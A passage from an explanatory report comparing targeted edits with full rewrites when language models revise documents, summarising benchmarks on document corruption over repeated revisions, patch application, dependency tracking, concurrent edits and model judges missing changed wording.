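| Model | Strict: under 25 words | Strict: 25–34 words | Strict: 35 words or more | Strict: all claims | Lenient: all claims |
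|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 80.9 | 75.2 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 | 52.8 | 51.5 | 62.4 | 99.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 | 44.4 | 31.0 | 44.1 | 83.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.8 | 56.1 | 25.3 | 38.5 | 99.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.3 | 42.6 | 28.1 | 37.8 | 99.7 |

Nearly all of the quotations from Claude Opus 5 passed the lenient test, but only 38% of its claims passed the strict one, which suggests that its quotations were usually relevant but left part of the claim without support. Long claims make this more likely because they contain more to support. If Claude Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5-mini, its strict rate would have been about 51%, so length explains roughly a third of the gap between them. The exact percentages depend on a single judge model, which often missed changed qualifications in Kaliutau's tests of reworded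 passages.

Ordinary links to sources have the same weakness. In the EBU study, 31% of all responses had significant problems with sourcing, including missing sources and claims that the cited page did not support. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began earlier, while his appeal was still under way. An exact quotation from the article would not have corrected ChatGPT's sentence, but a reader could have compared the two and noticed the difference. A system that returns only passages, like the one for hospital guidelines, avoids such mismatches because it makes no claims of its own, but readers then have to work out the answer themselves.

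## Is a targeted edit safer than a full rewrite when a model revises a document?

A full rewrite can introduce errors anywhere in a document. A targeted edit limits that risk to one passage, but it has to be applied in the right place. In a closely matched test on configuration files, a 2026 model's full rewrites were correct 98% of the time, while its patches were correct between 3% and 82% of the time, depending on the program that applied them.

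### Two ways to correct one figure

Suppose a clinic's 40-page report includes the sentence "Attendance fell from 418 patients in February to 412 in March." The March figure should be 421.

In a full rewrite, the model outputs the whole report again with the new figure in it. In a targeted edit, the model outputs only the replacement and its location, and a program makes the change in the stored report. The model can give the location by line number or by quoting the old text. It can also write a diff, a standard format that lists removed and added lines with their line numbers and often a few neighbouring lines.

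| Possible mistake | Full rewrite | Targeted edit |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or dropping text elsewhere | At any point in the report | Only if the edit lands in the wrong place or covers too much |
| Changing the wrong "412" | Yes | Yes |
| Failing to apply | No | Yes, if the location doesn't match the report |
| Stopping before the end of the report | Yes, if the model reaches its output limit | No |
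| Overwriting a colleague's recent changes | Anywhere in the report | Mainly in the same passage |
| Leaving a linked passage unchanged | Yes | Yes |

The last mistake is easy to make here. Since 421 is more than 418, "fell" is now wrong too, and if the summary gives the quarter's attendance as 1,236, that should become 1,245. A model that edits only one line may leave the old total in place, whereas rewriting the report includes rewriting the summary, which gives the model a chance to correct it.

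### Damage over twenty revisions

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much damage builds up when a model revises the same document repeatedly. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, recipes, subtitles, music notation and computer code. It has 310 sets of real documents, each with 5 to 10 editing tasks.

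Each task has an instruction that reverses it. For example, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original accounts, so the researchers can measure damage without writing a correct answer for each task.

They chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 interactions. Each interaction was a new session in which the model saw only the current documents and the instruction. The main documents were mostly 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that it didn't need. In the main experiment, models had no tools and wrote out every changed file in full.

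A program for each kind of document then compared the result with the original. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g does not lower the score, but writing 800 g does.

The table shows 5 of the 19 models. Scores are out of 100, and a large failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

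| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a large failure | Share of losses from large failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 72% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% | 96% |

The three best models lost an average of 25 points, and the average loss across all 19 was 50. Laban and colleagues describe the 25-point loss as 25% of document content, although the score is a weighted comparison, not a count of lost words. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, scored at least 98 in only 11 of the 52 domains.

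Large failures caused at least 80% of the losses for every model. A typical document often stayed nearly intact through several round trips and then lost a large part of its score in one, rather than losing a little at each step. Someone who found the first few revisions clean could easily stop checking too soon.

As models improved, the damage also shifted from mostly missing content to mostly altered content. In 38 of the domains, the researchers counted items such as ledger entries before and after editing. If 95 of 100 entries come back and the score is 75 out of 100, they attribute 5 points of the loss to missing entries and 20 to altered ones. Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude 4.6 models. This method slightly exaggerates the shift, since an invented entry can hide a missing one. Altered content is harder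 to notice than missing content because the document stays about the same length.

The damage was worse with longer documents, unneeded material and varied tasks. In a separate test on five kinds of document, GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. In the main test, removing the unneeded material raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. On a smaller set of documents, it finished at 87.1 when it repeated the same task ten times and at 66.9 when the tasks varied.

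These results show that repeated rewriting is risky, but not that retyping is the main cause. A model can copy every ledger entry correctly and still put some in the wrong file. Laban and colleagues cannot tell which of the two steps in a round trip caused an error, or whether the first step was done well. A model that ignored both instructions would get a perfect score, so they had GPT-5.4 judge whether models had attempted the tasks. It found a full or partial attempt in 94% of the steps it checked.

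The newest model with a known date in the study is from March 2026, so the scores may not describe current models. Scores had been rising fast until then, with OpenAI's models going from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months.

### Why tools did not help

Laban and colleagues gave four models tools to read files, write files and run code, so the models could edit a document with a search-and-replace or a short program instead of retyping it. All four scored lower with the tools than without them.

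| Model | Final score without tools | Final score with tools | Tasks done by running code | Tasks done by writing files directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 45% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 15% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 10% | 75% |

(In most of the remaining tasks, the models used both methods.)

The last column explains much of the result. The models could have made small changes, but they often wrote out the files themselves, as they had without tools. They also had two to five times as much text to process, because each tool call added to their input. The two models that ran code more often scored about 3 points lower with tools, while the other two scored 8 or 9 points lower.

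Targeted editing also had little chance to help with these tasks. Splitting accounts by category moves almost every entry, so there is no small passage to replace. Laban and colleagues excluded tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet. In a separate analysis, GPT-5.2 scored lower on tasks that involved splitting, merging or classifying content than on those that involved local changes to text, though the correlations were very weak.

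Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up from the same team, says that the set-up was simplified and does not represent commercial systems built for particular work. It says these systems can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools. The experiment shows that access to tools is not enough, but it does not test what happens when a model has to make a small edit.

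*Solvita* (2026) describes a system that solves programming problems by drafting a program and then repairing it. The paper compares rewriting the whole program with replacing only a quoted part of it, allowing up to eight rounds of repair for each method. On one set of problems, replacing parts raised the share solved from 75.8% to 82.4% with GPT-5.4 and from 73.9% to 80.6% with Claude Opus 4.6. Full rewrites often broke parts of the program that had already worked. However, a program is easier to repair than a report because tests can reveal what is still wrong.

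### The same small change, made in different ways

*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) compared methods on changes as small as the one in the clinic report. The documents were configuration files for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers. Each of the 83 tasks changed one value, such as a memory limit. Every method received the same correct change, so the test measured only how well the method applied it.

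Claude Sonnet 5 attempted each task five times as a full rewrite and five times as a diff. Davineni then applied the same 415 diffs with programs that differed in how closely a diff had to match the file.

| Method | Correct | Rejected | Wrong, with no error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rewrite | 97.6% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Diff, exact match required | 2.7% | 97.3% | 0% |
| Diff, line numbers ignored, one clear match required | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
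| Diff, tolerant matching | 82.4% | 3.6% | 14.0% |
| Diff, tolerant matching that also ignores spaces | 76.1% | 3.6% | 20.2% |
| Program finds the named value | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the rejected diffs had the right content but the wrong line numbers, which fits the earlier finding that models count badly. Tolerant programs applied many of them by accepting a looser match, but put some changes in the wrong place because the file has nearly identical lines for many services. A diff that raises a processor limit from 100 to 200 can match two services, and changing the wrong one still leaves a valid file.

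The full rewrites failed only 10 times in 415, but the failures were unpredictable. They occurred on six tasks that the model got right on other attempts, and some dropped the setting that the model was supposed to change. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, got only 2.4% of its rewrites right, and its output differed from the original in more than 900 lines on average. So a full rewrite can be safer than a loosely applied patch, but it can also be far more dangerous if the model isn't good enough.

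In the last row, someone names the service, the setting and the new value. A program finds the old value and replaces only those characters. If it finds no match or cannot choose between several, it is supposed to refuse. In a separate test with unusable locations, it refused 89% of the time. Its one known gap was in handling a shortcut that lets one setting reuse another's value. The shortcut led the program to change the wrong line.

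The 100% measures only the program, because Davineni supplied the correct setting and no model took part. If a model named the wrong service, the program would make an exact edit in the wrong place. About 80 of the 83 tasks also came from a single file, and the program is part of Davineni's own tool. Ordinary reports have no named settings, so a program would have to find "412" some other way.

### Finding the right passage in ordinary text

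A model can quote the old text to show where an edit goes, without using labels, but only if the quoted text appears only once in the document. If the clinic's pharmacy also filled 412 prescriptions, the instruction "replace 412 with 421" matches two places. Quoting the whole sentence would remove the ambiguity, but the model would then have to retype that sentence exactly.

Liu (2026), in *Copy-as-Decode*, tested search-and-replace editing on three collections of edits to code and short documents. Even with correct edits, it produced the exact expected result in only 81% to 94% of cases, because the quoted text sometimes occurred more than once. Liu instead has the model list the line ranges to keep and write only the new text between them, and a program then assembles the document. With the correct line ranges, this method reproduced all 482 expected documents.

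A targeted edit often fails when its line ranges are even slightly wrong. When Liu randomly shifted the correct start and end lines by up to one line, the share of exact results fell from 100% to 15%. A small model trained on a few hundred examples got both the ranges and the new text right in only 12% to 17% of its attempts to fix Python code. Printing line numbers in the source helps a model choose the range, but the model can still be off by one line and delete or repeat a sentence.

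### PatchWrite's two tests

*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes a system for revising scientific papers with numbered lines. The model names a range of up to 40 lines and writes its replacement. A program applies the edit and checks that the paper still compiles into a readable document. It also checks that every citation and number appears in an approved list or in the record of the experiments. If either check fails, the program restores the previous version.

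Yang tested the system on 24 very short papers, each with eight planted faults, such as an invented citation or a wrong result. In one scripted test that used no model, the targeted edits and the full rewrites both fixed every fault. However, all 192 rewrites also changed an unrelated line from "12 layers" to "16 layers", which none of the targeted edits did.

That contrast isn't evidence of how models behave, because Yang wrote the rewrites to include the extra change. The same is true of a comparison in which Yang and a friend preferred the targeted version in all 16 pairs they judged. The scripted test does show that compiling is a weak check, because every rewrite compiled even though each contained a false statement.

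In the other test, the model Qwen3.7-plus proposed its own edits for the same 192 faults:

- The program accepted 144 edits, or 75%.
- Of those, 135 fixed the fault as intended (94%).
- The line about 12 layers survived exactly in 136 of the accepted cases (94%).

The eight changed lines are probably less serious than they seem. In eight cases, the model fixed a stray mathematical symbol next to the "12" by formatting the number as mathematics instead of removing the symbol. These are probably the same eight cases, since the counts match, and if so, the paper still said 12 layers.

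All 48 rejected edits failed because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format does not allow. Yang then told the model to turn such lines into hidden comments, and the program accepted all 192 edits. With the new instructions, it accepted 87.5% of the edits from a second model, Kimi K2.6, and most of the rejections had a different cause. When an edit fails, PatchWrite rewrites the whole section, which brings back the risk it was meant to avoid.

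The checks also missed one wrong repair. The model replaced an invented citation with a real one that the same paper cited for a different claim. The program accepted the repair because the new citation was on the approved list.

Yang's live test shows that a model can usually produce valid edits on very short papers. It cannot show that targeted edits are safer, because Yang did not have a model rewrite the same papers in full. Yang is also affiliated with Solus, a writing platform that uses PatchWrite.

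### Changes that have to spread

An edit can be exact and still leave the document inconsistent, as the clinic's quarterly total shows. Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a system that looks for such links before it edits. A language model first maps the document, recording four kinds of link between its parts:

- one part refers to another by name, such as "Figure 3";
- one part needs another to make sense, such as a result that relies on an earlier definition;
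- one part contains another, as a section contains its paragraphs;
- two parts discuss similar topics.

When a user asks for a change, the system finds the passage and follows its links in both directions. It gives the model the most important linked passages, usually about 1,500 tokens in all. After the edit, it checks for broken references and for terms that no longer match.

Wang and colleagues tested this approach with six models on 1,900 edits. The average consistency score was 76.5%, compared with 56.6% when the models received the whole document. Without the map's record of dependencies, the score was only 62.5%. Giving a model the full text therefore did not ensure that it noticed what a change affected.

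The other system read the whole document but changed only the section named in the request, so the comparison did not test a patch against a full rewrite. That system also had little chance to correct a linked passage elsewhere. Programs measured consistency by checking references, terms and section numbers. These checks overlap with the ones LEDGER runs after each edit, but LEDGER still scored 71.1% without its final check.

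The benefit also depended on the kind of edit. LEDGER reached 86% consistency on changes to passages that other parts of the document refer to, but only 54% when it had to move or renumber sections. Its map relies on a model to recognise the links. The model would probably connect a sentence that mentions "Table 2" to that table, but it might miss that the word "fell" depends on whether 421 is more than 418.

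Documents also have links that don't show in their text. *DocOps* (2026) reports that agents often completed a local edit while damaging formulas, styles, bookmarks or other parts of the file's structure. In a spreadsheet, a model might replace a formula with its current value. The sheet would look right, but the number would no longer update when someone changed an input.

### When a colleague is editing too

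A full rewrite can also undo changes that the model never saw. Suppose a model reads the clinic report, and a colleague then corrects the staffing section. If the model saves its full rewrite, it overwrites the correction with the old staffing section. The attendance figure is right, so there is no sign that the correction was lost.

*RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ties each edit to the version of the document that the model read. Before the model changes anything, the system sets rules for which files may change, how many lines may change and which phrases must stay. It doesn't save the edit if the document has changed since the model read it or if the edit breaks a rule.

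The study tested three small models on papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, with a fault planted in each task between the edit and the save. The table shows how often each method completed the task and how often the planted fault ended up in the saved document.

| Method | Tasks completed | Faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Patch, no further checks | 46 of 180 | 132 |
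| Patch tied to the content it replaces | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Edit under rules written by one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Edit under rules that a second model reviewed | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Patching alone let most of the planted faults through. In a later test, Git, the standard program for merging changes to code, combined the versions without conflict in 176 of 180 cases but saved 123 faults. Git checks whether two changes overlap, but not whether the user wanted them. Because Chen and colleagues planted the faults, these counts show what each method lets through, not how often models make such mistakes. The rules also don't check whether an edit is true, so they would allow a wrong attendance figure on the right line.

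### Small edits are easier to check

After a targeted edit, a reviewer can compare the old sentence with the new one and then look for linked passages. A full rewrite might have changed any sentence, and a program's list of the differences is useful only if it is short. Claude Sonnet 5's rewrites of the configuration files typically changed only one line, so they were as easy to review as a patch. With Gemini 3.7 Flash's rewrites, a reviewer would have had to look for the one intended change among hundreds of others.

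Rewording the text around an error can also make model judges more likely to miss it. In Kaliutau's test, judges wrongly approved the same altered sentence more often when the rest of the passage was reworded too, with increases of 23 to 60 percentage points depending on the judge. No judge caught a change in the reworded passage that it had missed when the rest of the passage was left alone.

The judges seem to have understood the task. They accepted 909 of the 924 passages that differed from the original only in their heading, and rejected every passage that contradicted the original.

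Most of the rewrites also contained other possible changes of meaning, which gave the judges more reasons to reject the reworded passages and makes the rise in approvals more striking. These other changes also make the checklist's benefit harder to measure, because some of the extra rejections may have been for them rather than for the planted change. DeepSeek's response, for example, listed both the change from "often" to "always" and a second change elsewhere in the passage.

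The judges' explanations suggest that they missed some changes and noticed others but accepted them. For each wrongful approval, Kaliutau checked whether the explanation contained both the original word and its replacement. None of Gemma's 61 explanations did, but 13 of Qwen's 27 did. This is a rough measure, because a judge could mention both words without comparing them.

The test has other limits. Gemma wrote all the rewrites and was also one of the judges. The sentences came from a set chosen to contain clear changes, so the results don't show how often such errors pass in ordinary editing. A repeated sentence can change its meaning when the sentences around it change. In one rewrite, the sentence after the one containing "always" gave an exception, which made the claim less absolute. Kaliutau did not test human reviewers, who might be better or worse at spotting a changed word. He suggests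 showing them the original words next to the edited sentence, which is much easier when an edit changes one sentence than when it changes all of them.
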